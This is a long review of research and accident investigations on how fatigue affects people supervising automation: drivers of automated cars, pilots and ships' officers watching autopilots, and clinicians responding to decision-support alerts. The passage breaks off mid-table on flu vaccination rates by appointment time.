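Vogelpohl, Vollrath and Kühn (2017) measured how quickly people become drowsy in a simulated Level 3 car and how well they then take back control. They reported the study in *Übergabe von hochautomatisiertem Fahren zu manueller Steuerung* ("Handover from highly automated driving to manual control"), and an English version, *Asleep at the automated wheel*, followed in 2019.

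The researchers tested 60 people aged 18 to 87. Half slept an average of 4 hours 52 minutes the night before and came to the simulator between 8 p.m. and midnight. The others slept an average of 7 hours 52 minutes and came in the morning or afternoon. Half of each group drove by hand and half rode in the automated car. Those in the automated car had no phones and nothing to do, and the researchers told them they did not need to keep watching, because the car would always alert them.

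Every five minutes, trained raters watched each driver on an infrared camera for one minute and counted signs such as yawns and long blinks. They scored drowsiness from 0 to 8, where 3 was moderate, with eye closures lasting half a second to a second. Afterwards, drivers rated how sleepy they had been just before the takeover request, or before a similar warning in the manual car.

| | Time until half the group was at least moderately drowsy | Own sleepiness rating (1 to 9) |
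|---|---|---|
| **Automated, short sleep** | About 20 minutes | 7.3 |
| **Automated, full sleep** | 30 to 35 minutes | 6.9 |
| **Manual, short sleep** | About 35 minutes | 6.5 |
| **Manual, full sleep** | Not within the hour | 4.6 |

Rested people in the automated car became drowsy about as quickly as sleep-deprived people who drove themselves. The raters knew which group each driver was in, which may have influenced their scores, but the drivers' own ratings show a similar pattern.

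Rested drivers who reported nearly eight hours of sleep still became drowsy when driving with automation. After the drive, they felt about as alert as rested people who had driven by hand, whereas drivers with short sleep still felt sleepy. Vogelpohl and colleagues conclude that the rested drivers probably had fatigue from the task itself, which eases when the task stops. This bears on whether monotony causes fatigue or, as Flynn-Evans and colleagues suggested, only reveals existing sleepiness.

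Their rested drivers became much drowsier than Ahlström and colleagues' daytime drivers, who had to supervise a Level 2 car on a real road. The simulated car needed no supervision, and a mistake in a simulator can't hurt anyone. Level 3 drivers can also normally do other activities, and studies have found that these can reduce drowsiness. The 20 to 35 minutes in the table are therefore probably pessimistic for real trips.

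### Taking over while drowsy

If a sleep-deprived driver became moderately drowsy after at least 15 minutes, the experimenters triggered a takeover request. Everyone else received one after about an hour. Heavy rain started, and the car sounded an alarm and displayed the request. Five seconds later, a car ahead braked from 120 to 80 km/h.

Nobody crashed. The drivers using automation had their hands on the wheel after an average of 1.7 seconds and a foot on or just above the pedals after 2.8 seconds. Those with short sleep took an average of 3.6 seconds to switch the automation off and the rested group took 2.5 seconds, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24).

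This comparison cannot show how much drowsiness slows people down, because both groups were drowsy by then. *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, an English summary of the experiment, reports that the rested automated drivers had an average drowsiness score of 3.2 near the end of the hour. The team's previous experiment is a better comparison, because its drivers had spent only about five minutes in automated driving. They needed 2.6 seconds in the same situation. On average, then, an hour of monotony did not slow rested people.

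Four of the short sleepers, about 30% of the group, were much slower than the group's average suggests, taking between 5 and 8 seconds to switch the automation off. The raters had scored three of the four as severely drowsy. In the minute before the request, all four had closed their eyes for long periods, and two had shown microsleeps or rolling eyes. But all four had their eyes open when the request came, so a camera system that checked only at that moment would have classified them as ready.

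Their delay did no harm partly because the automation kept driving until they switched it off. After ten seconds without a response, it would have slowed the car to a stop or followed the car ahead at a safe distance. A Level 2 driver who has missed a mistake by the car may not have this protection.

Drivers can have their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic around them. After the warning, people who had been driving manually took 3.4 seconds on average to look at the speedometer, while those who had been using automation took 6.3 seconds. It took about 6.5 seconds for 90% of the manual drivers to look, and 13.8 seconds for 90% of the automated drivers. Short sleep made no detectable difference to this delay, which suggests that the delay came mainly from not having been in control of the car.

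The two groups also reacted differently to the braking car. Within 4.5 seconds, 87% of the automated drivers had braked hard, compared with 23% of the manual drivers. Most manual drivers (60%) changed lanes and overtook instead. Vogelpohl and colleagues suggest that drivers who had just taken over braked to give themselves more time.

Other research on drowsy takeovers is mixed. Wörle and Metz cite a 2017 study by Kreuzmair and colleagues that found worse takeovers among fatigued drivers, and a 2017 study by Feldhütter and colleagues that found no effect. Wörle and Metz also count Vogelpohl and colleagues' experiment as evidence of harm, although its 2017 report supports this only for a minority of sleep-deprived drivers.

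The timing of the takeover request may explain some of the disagreement. In *Effect of prolonged periods of conditionally automated driving* (2019), a quarter of the drivers in conditions meant to tire them showed strong signs of fatigue for a while or fell asleep, mostly after 20 to 40 minutes. Their takeovers after 60 minutes were no worse than those of drivers the experimenters had kept alert. But drowsiness comes and goes, so some drivers may have recovered by the time the researchers tested them. Triggering the request when a driver looks drowsy, as Vogelpohl and colleagues did, is a stricter test.

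### Waking up to a takeover request

A driver who has fallen asleep also faces sleep inertia, the grogginess and slow thinking that follow waking, while the brain still produces some of the slow waves of sleep. Its severity depends on the time of day, how much the person has slept recently and how deeply they were sleeping. It is worst after waking from deep sleep (N3) and somewhat less severe after stable sleep (N2). It is also worse when something wakes people, as a takeover request would, than when they wake by themselves.

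Sleep inertia has caused problems in other jobs that involve automation. Investigators identified it as the main cause of a 2011 incident on an Air Canada flight that injured seven passengers. The first officer had returned to duty less than a minute after waking from a nap.

Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, asked 24 people to nap for 20, 40 or 60 minutes in a simulated self-driving car. The participants had slept about four hours the night before and came to the simulator in the evening. The car reclined the seat for the nap and raised it when it issued the takeover request. Drivers then had up to 30 seconds to take control before driving manually into a town. For comparison, they also took over after listening to a podcast for five minutes while awake.

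The length of the nap made little difference, but the depth of sleep just before the takeover request mattered. Drivers made more errors after waking from N2 or N3 than when they had been awake. Their takeover times rose clearly only after N1, with a non-significant trend after N2 and N3. Someone who has been sleeping deeply can therefore take the wheel fairly promptly and still drive worse, so measuring only takeover time would miss most of the harm.

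Laboratory research, by contrast, has found that sleep inertia harms speed more than accuracy. Drivers who have to take over a moving car may prioritize responding quickly and make more errors as a result, although the experiment did not test this.

Tomzig and colleagues also found that after people woke from N2 or N3 sleep, their brains showed more slow waves and they felt sleepier, but their hearts beat faster. They call this the "arousal paradox" and suggest that the stress of having to act while groggy speeds up the heart. A fast heartbeat right after waking therefore doesn't show that a driver is ready.

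These results have limits. The researchers could not assign people to a depth of sleep, so those who slept deeply may have been the sleepiest to begin with. The drive in which people stayed awake always came before the nap on the same evening. The drivers also had permission to sleep and a reclining seat, conditions closer to Level 4 than to Level 3.

How much time a driver needs after waking is uncertain. *Resync* (2021) summarizes earlier experiments by Johanna Wörle and her colleagues, in which drivers reacted about three seconds more slowly after sleep. Sixty seconds was enough for them to take over, but they drove significantly worse when they had only 15 seconds. In Wörle, Metz and Baumann's *Sleep inertia in automated driving* (2021), observers scored takeovers after confirmed stable sleep and found driving errors, and people also drove worse afterwards. Hirsch, Diederichs and colleagues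 argue in *Sleep and take-over in automated driving* (2020) that a few seconds is not enough time to adjust the seat, regain control and recover. But Wörle and Metz report that short naps did not harm takeovers or driving in Hirsch and colleagues' experiment, possibly because short naps tend to be light.

Grogginess after a nap affects driving differently from ordinary sleepiness. *Differential effects of driver sleepiness and sleep inertia on driving behavior*, by Wörle, Metz and colleagues, compared the two in a ten-minute simulated drive. Drivers in both states had trouble keeping a steady lane position and speed. Only those who had just napped slowed down to compensate, and only their lane keeping recovered quickly.

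Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep in automated driving*, likewise found that sleepy people's driving performance kept getting worse as they drove, whereas after a nap it stayed at a fairly constant low level. Whether performance recovers within minutes after a nap may depend on the measure. Either way, a tired driver who naps and has enough time to wake up may be safer than one who fights sleep for the whole trip, but Level 3 drivers can't count on having that time.

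### Trust and the decision to sleep

Drivers who trust a car more may let themselves become drowsier in it. Kundinger, Wintersberger and Riener (2019), in *(Over)Trust in Automated Driving*, gave 30 people a 45-minute ride in a Level 2 car on a test track, and measured their trust before and after the ride and their sleepiness during it. Trust rose significantly, and people who trusted the car more showed greater signs of drowsiness.

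Trust may have led people to relax and stop watching. But a drowsy driver may also notice fewer of the car's small mistakes and so finish the ride trusting it more. The study did not manipulate trust, so its results are consistent with either explanation.

Wörle and Metz studied how people adapt to a simulated Level 3 car over six drives. They did not expect anyone to sleep, because they had told participants, using the wording of German law, to remain alert enough to take over. But recordings of brain activity confirmed that 14 of the 30 participants fell asleep at least once during two deliberately monotonous drives, one of which began at 6 a.m. after no more than four hours of sleep.

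After the first drive, 17 participants said that they would sleep at least occasionally if they owned such a car. Twelve of these 17 slept during the study, compared with two of the 13 who said they would never do so. The 17 willing drivers also looked at the road less and, by the last drive, trusted the car more. Eleven of them had correctly answered that sleeping was not allowed.

The two groups slept for different shares of the drive after the short night, but not on the other monotonous drive. Willingness alone therefore did not put people to sleep. Sleep loss seems to have done so, but mostly in those who were willing to sleep.

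Wörle and Metz also found that, on the drive after the short night, the willing drivers were asleep more often than the unwilling drivers when a takeover request came, but made fewer errors, even after sleep. The table gives the share of takeovers in which observers saw errors rather than minor imperfections, for the two situations the paper reports in detail. Drivers had 15 seconds to respond.

| | Heavy rain | Motorway exit |
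|---|---|---|
| **Unwilling to sleep, awake** | 7 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| **Unwilling to sleep, asleep** | 1 of 2 | None asleep |
| **Willing to sleep, awake** | 4 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
| **Willing to sleep, asleep** | 4 of 11 | 4 of 4 |

The willing drivers had an advantage only in the rain. Wörle and Metz place it at the exit in their discussion, but this must be a mistake, since every willing driver made errors there. Across both situations, the two groups made errors at nearly the same rate, the willing drivers in 23 of 31 takeovers (74%) and the unwilling drivers in 18 of 24 (75%).

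Even in the rain, there were too few takeovers to support a strong conclusion. Only two unwilling drivers were asleep when the request came, so the study can't compare how willing and unwilling drivers perform after sleep. The willing drivers who were asleep made 4 errors in 11 takeovers, and the unwilling drivers who were awake made 7 in 10. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in five if the two groups had the same error rate.

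Wörle and Metz suggest that people who are willing to sleep may be right to feel confident. One participant was a paramedic who was used to napping on call and then responding quickly. If people with little sleep inertia (grogginess after waking) are more willing to nap, sleepers could do well even if sleep would impair other people. The study also did not report how deeply people were sleeping when the request came, and a light doze should do less harm than deep sleep.

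The evidence is stronger that people who say they would sleep are more likely to do so, at least in a simulator. On a real road, fear of a crash might keep more of them awake. In interviews after the last drive, only 7 of 22 participants said they would sleep in a real car, perhaps because they were embarrassed to admit it face to face. Several said they would do so only after using the car for a while without problems. If they meant it, the risk would grow as owners gained experience with a reliable car.

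### Crashes on real roads

In a 2023 interview study by Nordhoff and colleagues, cited by Wörle and Metz, 15 of 103 users of a Level 2 system said they had been fatigued or had let their minds wander while using it on real roads. News reports have also described drivers asleep in Level 2 cars, but many of the videos behind these reports are unverified. A limited search found no safety agency investigation establishing that a driver using such a system had fallen asleep before a crash.

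The most recent major investigation concerns distraction and alcohol. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two crashes from early 2024 that killed three people. In each, a Ford using the hands-free Level 2 system BlueCruise hit a stationary vehicle on a highway at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before the impact. Moments earlier, a driver ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicle.

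In the San Antonio crash, the NTSB found that the infotainment screen had distracted the driver, who relied too much on the automation. In the Philadelphia crash, it found that the driver failed to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, likely from a phone. Its statement of probable cause does not mention fatigue, although the crash happened at 3:16 a.m., during the circadian low, when drivers are prone to sleepiness.

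A driver who fails to brake or steer may be asleep, drunk or looking at a screen, and the vehicle's movements look the same in each case. Investigators of the San Antonio crash had data on where the driver was looking in the last five seconds before it, but such data isn't always available. The NTSB found that without federal rules on recording data from partial automation, critical information about these crashes remains inconsistent and hard for investigators to obtain. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that drowsy drivers rarely crash while using these systems.

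## How well do tired pilots and ships' officers watch an autopilot?

Tired pilots and ships' officers sometimes fall asleep while an autopilot steers, occasionally when nobody else is awake. Researchers have barely tested whether tired crews who stay awake watch an autopilot worse than rested crews do. Even in ordinary conditions, experienced airline pilots missed a quarter of their altitude calls in a simulator.

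### The job during cruise

On a long flight, the crew is busy during takeoff, climb, descent and landing. During the cruise, which can last ten hours or more, the autopilot does nearly all the flying. One pilot, the "pilot flying", sets the autopilot's course and altitude. The other, the "pilot monitoring", usually handles the radio and watches the instruments and the first pilot's actions. Each is supposed to catch the other's mistakes. On a ship at sea, one officer is normally in charge of the bridge, with a sailor as lookout, particularly at night.

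Many of these crews work through the circadian low. A pilot with a 3 a.m. departure must either sleep in the early evening, when most people find it hard to fall asleep, or start work after a full day awake.

Airline pilots keep the autopilot on for almost the whole cruise, so fatigue can affect how closely they watch it much more than how often they use it. Some pilots use the autopilot as a backup when sleepy, but NASA does not say whether they then monitor it less. This can be sensible, because the autopilot will hold the aircraft's altitude through a microsleep and a drowsy pilot flying by hand may not.

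### How often do pilots fall asleep?

In 2023 the safety consultancy Baines Simmons surveyed almost 6,900 European pilots for the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions. About three in four reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. The survey may overstate the problem, because it was voluntary, pilots worried about fatigue had the most reason to respond, and the association campaigns on fatigue. But people don't notice all of their microsleeps, which would make the figure too low.

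In 2025 the German pilots' union Vereinigung Cockpit reported that 93% of the more than 900 pilots who answered its survey had napped during a flight in recent months. This is weak evidence of how often pilots fall asleep unintentionally, because pilots can agree that one of them will nap while the other stays awake.

Recordings of brain activity can detect sleep that pilots don't remember or admit. In a 1994 NASA study of scheduled flights across the Pacific, Mark Rosekind and his colleagues recorded a group of nine pilots who had no planned chance to nap. Some fell asleep in their seats, although they knew they were being recorded. Nine people are too few to show how common this is, but the result confirms that unplanned sleep happens on the flight deck.

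### What pilots miss when they are awake

Pilots can also fail to monitor with their eyes open. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) used a full-motion simulator to test 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Each acted as pilot monitoring and had to call out nine altitudes as the aircraft descended. Airlines introduced procedures like this after a 1972 crash in which a crew preoccupied with a faulty indicator light did not notice that their aircraft was losing height.

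The pilots missed 35 of the 142 calls that the researchers could score, and only one pilot made all nine. An experimenter sat behind them throughout, so they were probably at least as careful as they would be on an ordinary flight.

Other duties explain some of the misses. Pilots made 82% of the calls that came due while they were only monitoring, but 42% of those that came due while they were talking or operating equipment. Still, 20 of the 35 misses came when pilots appeared free to watch, because they were usually not visibly busy.

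About every two minutes, the experimenter also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 36% of the time. The table shows how often they had made the last altitude call due before each question, grouped by their answer.

| | Arrival (one altitude call after another) | Approach (breaks between calls) |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinking about the flight** | 53 of 58 (91%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
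| **Thinking about something else** | 15 of 22 (68%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

Pilots whose minds wandered missed more calls during the arrival, but during the approach they did better than pilots who said they were thinking about the flight. Casner and Schooler suggest that pilots saved their daydreaming for the gaps between calls when there were gaps, and daydreamed anyway when there were none. If so, good monitoring depends partly on judging when it is safe to stop paying attention, and tired pilots may have less control over when they stop. The experiment did not test whether tiredness has this effect, because the researchers did not vary how tired the pilots were.

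Pilots' minds also wandered more when they had less responsibility for the aircraft. At the highest level of automation, both pilots were mostly watching the automation fly, but pilots reported unrelated thoughts 41% of the time as pilot monitoring and 21% as pilot flying. When they were monitoring, it made no significant difference whether the other pilot was using the automation or flying by hand. Being the pilot monitoring may therefore reduce engagement more than automation does.

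The pilots' performance did not decline during a flight segment, although vigilance often declines within 15 minutes in laboratory tests. Casner and Schooler think that frequent interruptions kept the pilots from staring at the instruments for long. But the segments lasted only about 16 minutes and covered descents, which are far busier than the cruise, so the results don't show how well pilots watch an altitude that has not changed for six hours.

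Casner and Schooler's earlier paper, *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), linked automation to daydreaming. It cites experiments in which pilots using high levels of automation could not answer basic questions about their situation or, in one case, did not know where they were. These problems arise without sleep loss, so a study of tired pilots needs a rested group to show how much fatigue adds.

### Sleep loss and pilots' skills

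Only one of the sleep deprivation experiments discussed here was designed to study pilots' skills, and its participants were students rather than pilots. In *A Pilot Study Exploring the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Analogue Measures*, O'Hagan, Issartel and colleagues (2018) recruited seven male university students with an average age of 21. Each spent two 24-hour periods in the laboratory, one with eight hours set aside for sleep and one with none, and took the same tests at the start and after 8, 16 and 24 hours.

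O'Hagan and colleagues based their tests on the eight core competencies that the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, lists for pilots. One of these is managing the aircraft's flight path with automation. They mention it but did not test it, so the study gives no direct evidence on how sleep loss affects the supervision of an autopilot.

After 24 hours awake, the students felt more fatigued, had more lapses on the PVT and reacted more slowly. The paper's abstract states that fatigue decreased, but the results show that it rose. The students were also slower to place pegs in a board with their dominant hand.

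They were also slower on a test that requires ignoring a conflicting word, such as "red" written in blue, an ability pilots need when they switch between tasks. But this difference between the two conditions had already appeared at 16 hours, when the students had apparently been awake equally long in both, since the sleep came later. Lost sleep can't explain the difference at 16 hours, which makes the result at 24 hours harder to trust.

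Sleep loss had no detectable effect on the students' memory for digits or on their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening during a simulated landing. The study had only seven participants, so it could easily have missed real effects. The students also rated their own awareness, and O'Hagan and colleagues note that such ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness.

Accident investigations are the other main source of evidence. They describe what real crews did at work, but only on flights and voyages that went wrong, so an officer who falls asleep for ten minutes on an empty ocean will probably never appear in one.

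### China Airlines 006: an autopilot that hid a problem

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising at 41,000 feet, about ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles, when the outer engine on the right wing lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could tilt the wings to resist this, but it did not move the rudder, which a pilot would normally use to correct for a failed engine.

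The captain left the autopilot on and concentrated on the falling airspeed. The autopilot kept correcting until it had little control left to apply. When he switched it off to lower the nose, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before he regained control. Two people suffered serious injuries, and the crew landed in San Francisco.

The NTSB concluded that the captain was preoccupied with the engine problem and did not properly monitor the flight instruments. It named his overreliance on the autopilot after the engine lost power as a contributing factor. The board also discussed fatigue but did not include it in the probable cause. The upset happened shortly after 2 a.m. Taipei time, when the crew would normally have been asleep.

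The case is therefore good evidence of overreliance but weak evidence that tiredness caused it. A rested captain dealing with a failed engine could also have focused too much on one instrument and neglected the others. Sleep loss harms attention, so fatigue may have made this more likely, but nobody can say how the same captain would have performed at noon by his body clock.

The captain's task was also harder than checking a wrong diagnosis, as the sleep-deprived students in Berlin had to do. They had an alarm and a diagnosis on the screen that they could test against a few readings. The 747's autopilot gave the captain no diagnosis to check, and it masked the growing problem by compensating for it. He had to look for the evidence himself in the aircraft's attitude and the position of the controls.

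### Batik Air 6723: both pilots asleep

On 25 January 2024, both pilots of a Batik Air Airbus A320 with 153 passengers fell asleep on a flight from Kendari, in eastern Indonesia, to Jakarta. This account comes from the *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2025) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, which reconstructed the flight from the recorders. Times are in Jakarta time.

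The pilots had started work at about 1:30 a.m. and flown to Kendari first. The captain had slept for two hours the evening before. The first officer had been moving house and had month-old twins at home. He had tried to sleep from 7 p.m. to midnight but woke several times to help with the babies. Before the first flight, he told the captain that he hadn't rested enough, and he slept in the cockpit for about half an hour on the way out.

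On the return flight, the captain asked at 7:37 a.m. if he could sleep, and the first officer agreed. The captain woke at 8:22 and offered to swap. The first officer declined, and the captain went back to sleep. That left the tired first officer as both pilot flying and pilot monitoring.

Soon afterwards, the first officer switched the autopilot from following the planned route to holding a heading he selected, so that he could steer around bad weather. At 8:43, with the heading set to 250 degrees (roughly west-southwest), he acknowledged an instruction from the Jakarta controller and fell asleep moments later.

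At 8:56 the controller asked how long the aircraft would stay on its heading, and nobody answered. Over the next 15 minutes, Jakarta controllers called 14 times and asked other crews to try. The captain woke at about 9:11, saw that the aircraft was off course and woke the first officer. By then the aircraft had not made a radio call for 28 minutes, long enough for an airliner at a typical cruising speed of 450 knots to cover about 210 nautical miles (390 kilometers). The flight landed safely.

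KNKT concluded that both pilots were already fatigued before the first flight. Their schedules were legal, since the rules required nine hours of rest and the captain had had 35 hours off and the first officer 53. The investigators blamed the way the pilots used that time and the airline's lack of detailed guidance on how much to sleep and when. A company nurse had passed both men as fit based only on a blood pressure check and an alcohol test.

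KNKT also pointed to the body clock, citing ICAO guidance that night flying moves a pilot's sleepiest time from about 5:20 a.m. to about 8:10 a.m., close to when the first officer fell asleep. This is the weakest part of the fatigue analysis, because a body clock adapts slowly and he had slept at night, at home, on the days before. A broken night and nearly nine hours awake since midnight, apart from one short nap, are enough to explain why he fell asleep.

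KNKT listed three contributing factors, none of which concerns automation: the lack of guidance on managing fatigue, the decision to fly while fatigued together with a disrupted body clock, and the lack of a clear procedure for checking the cockpit. But the investigators did establish that the autopilot worked correctly and kept following the last instruction it had received. If the first officer had fallen asleep before he changed the mode, the aircraft would have kept to its route, and the controller might have taken longer to realize that anything was wrong.

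One pilot slept, relying on the first officer to be awake, and the first officer had so little to do that nothing kept him from falling asleep too. The first officer did not overtrust the autopilot in the sense of accepting a wrong output. KNKT thought that pilots probably regarded sleeping in flight as a normal way to make up for short sleep beforehand.

The airline required cabin crew to check the cockpit every 30 minutes but did not specify how. A flight attendant counted an interphone conversation at 8:29 as a check. The next check was due at about 8:59, 12 minutes before the captain woke, and anyone who had looked into the cockpit then would probably have found both pilots asleep.

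The pilots did not respond to the controller, although the cockpit loudspeaker was loud enough for them to hear if they had been awake. Ordinary radio calls are therefore a poor alarm for sleeping pilots. When the captain finally answered, he told the controller there had been a radio problem, but investigators found the radio working normally. Without the voice recorder, the flight might have been mistaken for a case of lost communication, so other cases of two sleeping pilots may be missing from the records.

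### NCL Salten: a ship that didn't turn

At about 5:15 a.m. on 22 May 2025, the container ship NCL Salten ran ashore in Norway's Trondheim fjord, according to Riviera's *Container ship runs aground next to a house in Norway*. Schuler (2025) reports in *Second Officer Charged in Containership’s Grounding Near Norwegian Home* that the 135-meter ship had been moving at about 16 knots (roughly 500 meters a minute) and stopped seven meters from a cabin.

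Police charged the second officer of the NCL Salten with negligent navigation. SWZ|Maritime's *Salvage NCL Salten successful, ship taken to port* (2025) cites a prosecutor who said the officer had told police that he fell asleep while alone on duty. CBS News' *A 440-foot ship nearly hit a Norway cabin as its owner slept* cites a Norwegian news agency's report that he was the only person on the bridge and did not change course as he should have when the ship entered the fjord. A post in the maritime forum thread *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway* makes the unconfirmed claim that the lookout had gone off watch at 4:20 a.m.

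Ships have a bridge navigational watch alarm system meant to prevent this kind of accident. It sounds if the officer doesn't respond to it every few minutes, and then alerts others on board. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that Norwegian inspectors found the system had been off before the grounding, which fits the officer's statement that no alarm sounded.

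The police and inspectors established that the alarm was off and that the officer said he had been asleep. Neither fact shows why he was sleepy, whether from short sleep, the early hour, a long spell of duty or a monotonous watch. The steady course suggests that an autopilot was steering, since a ship without one would probably have wandered, but the evidence from the police and inspectors doesn't cover the autopilot.

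The cause can be hard to establish, as a fuller investigation of a similar case shows. On 13 October 2024, the chief officer of the cargo ship Kairit fell asleep on the bridge near the Danish coast with the watch alarm off. According to the Marine Safety Investigation Unit's *MV Kairit Near-grounding in Danish territorial waters* (2025), Malta's official account, he had probably been awake from about 7 a.m. to 10 p.m. in port, had at most two hours of rest and then began a seven-hour watch at midnight. The ship had only two navigating officers, and its eight cabins left no room for a third.

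At about 5:40 a.m. the chief officer sent the lookout on a routine safety round, sat down and fell asleep. Swedish traffic controllers had already called the ship once because it had not changed course, and thought he sounded tired. When the ship missed another turn, they and their Danish colleagues tried radio calls, digital alerts and telephone calls without waking him. The master came up to start his watch at 6:50 and found the ship 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the shore.

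Yet the Marine Safety Investigation Unit reported no strong, clear indications of fatigue. The officer's recorded rest met the legal minimum, nobody knew how well he had slept, and he felt fine the next day. The investigators did not rule fatigue out, and they counted his work schedule in port as a contributing factor. They could not settle the question even after reconstructing his hours, so the early statements about NCL Salten cannot establish whether fatigue played a part in that case.

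The master and the chief officer of the Kairit also could not remember whether anyone had switched the alarm on after leaving port. The alarm is meant to check on the officer, but it works only if the crew remember to switch it on, and in both cases nothing else took its place.

Other ships have gone aground in much the same way. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015) describes a workboat skipper who switched on the autopilot about a quarter of an hour after leaving the quay, set a course for a beacon on an island, sat down and fell asleep, and the boat ran aground on that island. In New Zealand, TAIC's *Fatigue led cruise vessel impacting Doubtful Sound mountainside* reports that investigators thought it "virtually certain" that the fatigued master of a cruise vessel fell asleep at the helm in January 2024.

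When an aircraft at 36,000 feet is on the wrong heading, there is usually time for someone to wake up, though the aircraft may come too close to others. A ship near the coast may have only minutes before it needs to turn. In both cases the autopilot holds a course that was right when a person chose it.

### Should one pilot be enough during cruise?

Some manufacturers, including Airbus and Dassault, have worked on designs that would let one pilot handle the cruise while the other rests away from the controls. Regulators call these extended minimum-crew operations. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published research concluding that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls.

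Supporters argue that the cruise needs little work from either pilot, and that taking turns in a proper bunk would give both more sleep. Long flights, which now need three or four pilots, could also carry fewer. Better automation could handle emergencies until the resting pilot returned, and sensors could detect a pilot who is becoming drowsy or ill.

EASA's concerns include a lone pilot becoming incapacitated or falling asleep, the loss of cross-checking, and toilet breaks. A resting pilot might also have to handle an emergency immediately after waking, a concern that the experiments on drivers woken from naps partly support. Pilots' unions oppose the idea on similar grounds and see it as a first step towards single-pilot airliners.

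Casner and Schooler's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a second pilot helps. In automated flight, the pilot flying had unrelated thoughts 21% of the time and the pilot monitoring 41%. If their lapses were independent, both would be distracted about 9% of the time (0.21 × 0.41). A lone pilot who daydreamed 21% of the time, like the pilot flying, would leave the aircraft unwatched more than twice as often. But a lone pilot might concentrate harder, knowing that nobody else was watching, or might daydream more with nobody to talk to.

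Fatigue makes the second pilot less of a safeguard than this calculation suggests. The two pilots fly the same schedule, often after the same early start, so when one is sleepy the other probably is too. On the Batik Air flight, both had slept badly before a night departure. Supporters of the change can argue that crews already leave one tired pilot in charge, without the bunk, the sensors or the rules. Opponents can answer that the pilot left in charge of the Batik Air flight also fell asleep.

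## Do clinicians respond differently to decision support late in a shift?

Clinicians order fewer flu vaccinations late in the clinic day, and radiologists make more of their serious errors late in long shifts. Neither finding shows whether tired clinicians rely more on software or less. The closest studies, on AI-assisted colonoscopy, have conflicting results. A search that included research from 2025 and 2026 found no studies that tested whether clinicians accept more wrong AI advice as a shift goes on.

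### Dismissing a reminder, accepting a diagnosis

Clinical decision support is software that gives advice about a particular patient. Some programs interrupt with an alert that the patient is due for a vaccine or that two drugs interact, and the clinician either accepts the advice or closes the alert. Others offer a diagnosis, for example by marking a suspicious spot on a scan. Unlike an autopilot, which keeps flying unless a pilot intervenes, most hospital software waits for a clinician to respond.

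A tired doctor who wants to save effort might follow fewer of the reminders but accept more of the diagnostic program's suggestions. Acting on a vaccine reminder means talking to the patient and placing an order, while closing the box takes one click. With a diagnosis, agreeing with the program is easier than questioning it.

Suppose a doctor accepts 40 of 100 reminders and 70 of 100 suggested diagnoses when rested, but 20 reminders and 90 diagnoses when tired (invented figures). She accepts 110 of the 200 suggestions either way, so a hospital that tracked only her overall acceptance rate would conclude that tiredness made no difference.

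A doctor can be right to dismiss advice, because the patient may have had the recommended vaccine elsewhere, or the doctor may already know about a drug interaction and be monitoring it.

### Alert fatigue is not tiredness

Alert fatigue is a decline in clinicians' response to alerts when they receive too many. It is different from tiredness, so a well-rested doctor can have it, and a doctor at the end of a night shift may not if her software rarely interrupts her.

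People often explain alert fatigue as desensitization, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared this explanation with cognitive overload, in which clinicians get so much information that they struggle to tell useful alerts from useless ones.

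The study used the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centers in and around New York, from January 2010 to June 2013. Their decision support software had issued almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts.

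Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was about 30% lower for each extra reminder they received per visit, and about 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. A repeat was a reminder that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed later repeats of it 88% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it.

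The evidence for desensitization was weaker. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders for at least six months each, and acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one. That was a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization, and in an earlier trial that the paper cites, clinicians' response to one type of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

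Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* mostly described overload and bad timing. One complained about alerts that appear when a clinician opens a patient's chart for another reason. Fewer and better-timed alerts might fix these problems, but more sleep would not.

Ancker and colleagues found no link between how often clinicians accepted alerts and how many patients or visits they had in a year. But yearly volume is a poor measure of tiredness, because a clinician with more visits may work more days rather than longer ones. They also compared clinicians with each other, whereas a study of fatigue would compare the same clinician at different hours. None of the studies discussed here measured how often clinicians dismiss alerts at each hour of a shift.

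Such a study would also need alerts that rested clinicians accept reasonably often. If they accept fewer than 1% of drug alerts, fatigue can hardly lower that rate.

### Flu vaccinations through the clinic day

Kim, Day and colleagues (2018), in *Variations in Influenza Vaccination by Clinic Appointment Time*, address the question more directly because they recorded the hour of each visit. They studied 11 primary care practices at the University of Pennsylvania Health System over three flu seasons from 2014 to 2017. The table shows the share of eligible patients for whom staff ordered a vaccine at their first visit of the season.

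| Appointment time | Vaccine ordered |
|---|---|
| **8 to 10 a.m.** | About 44% |
| **11 a.m.** | 41.2% |
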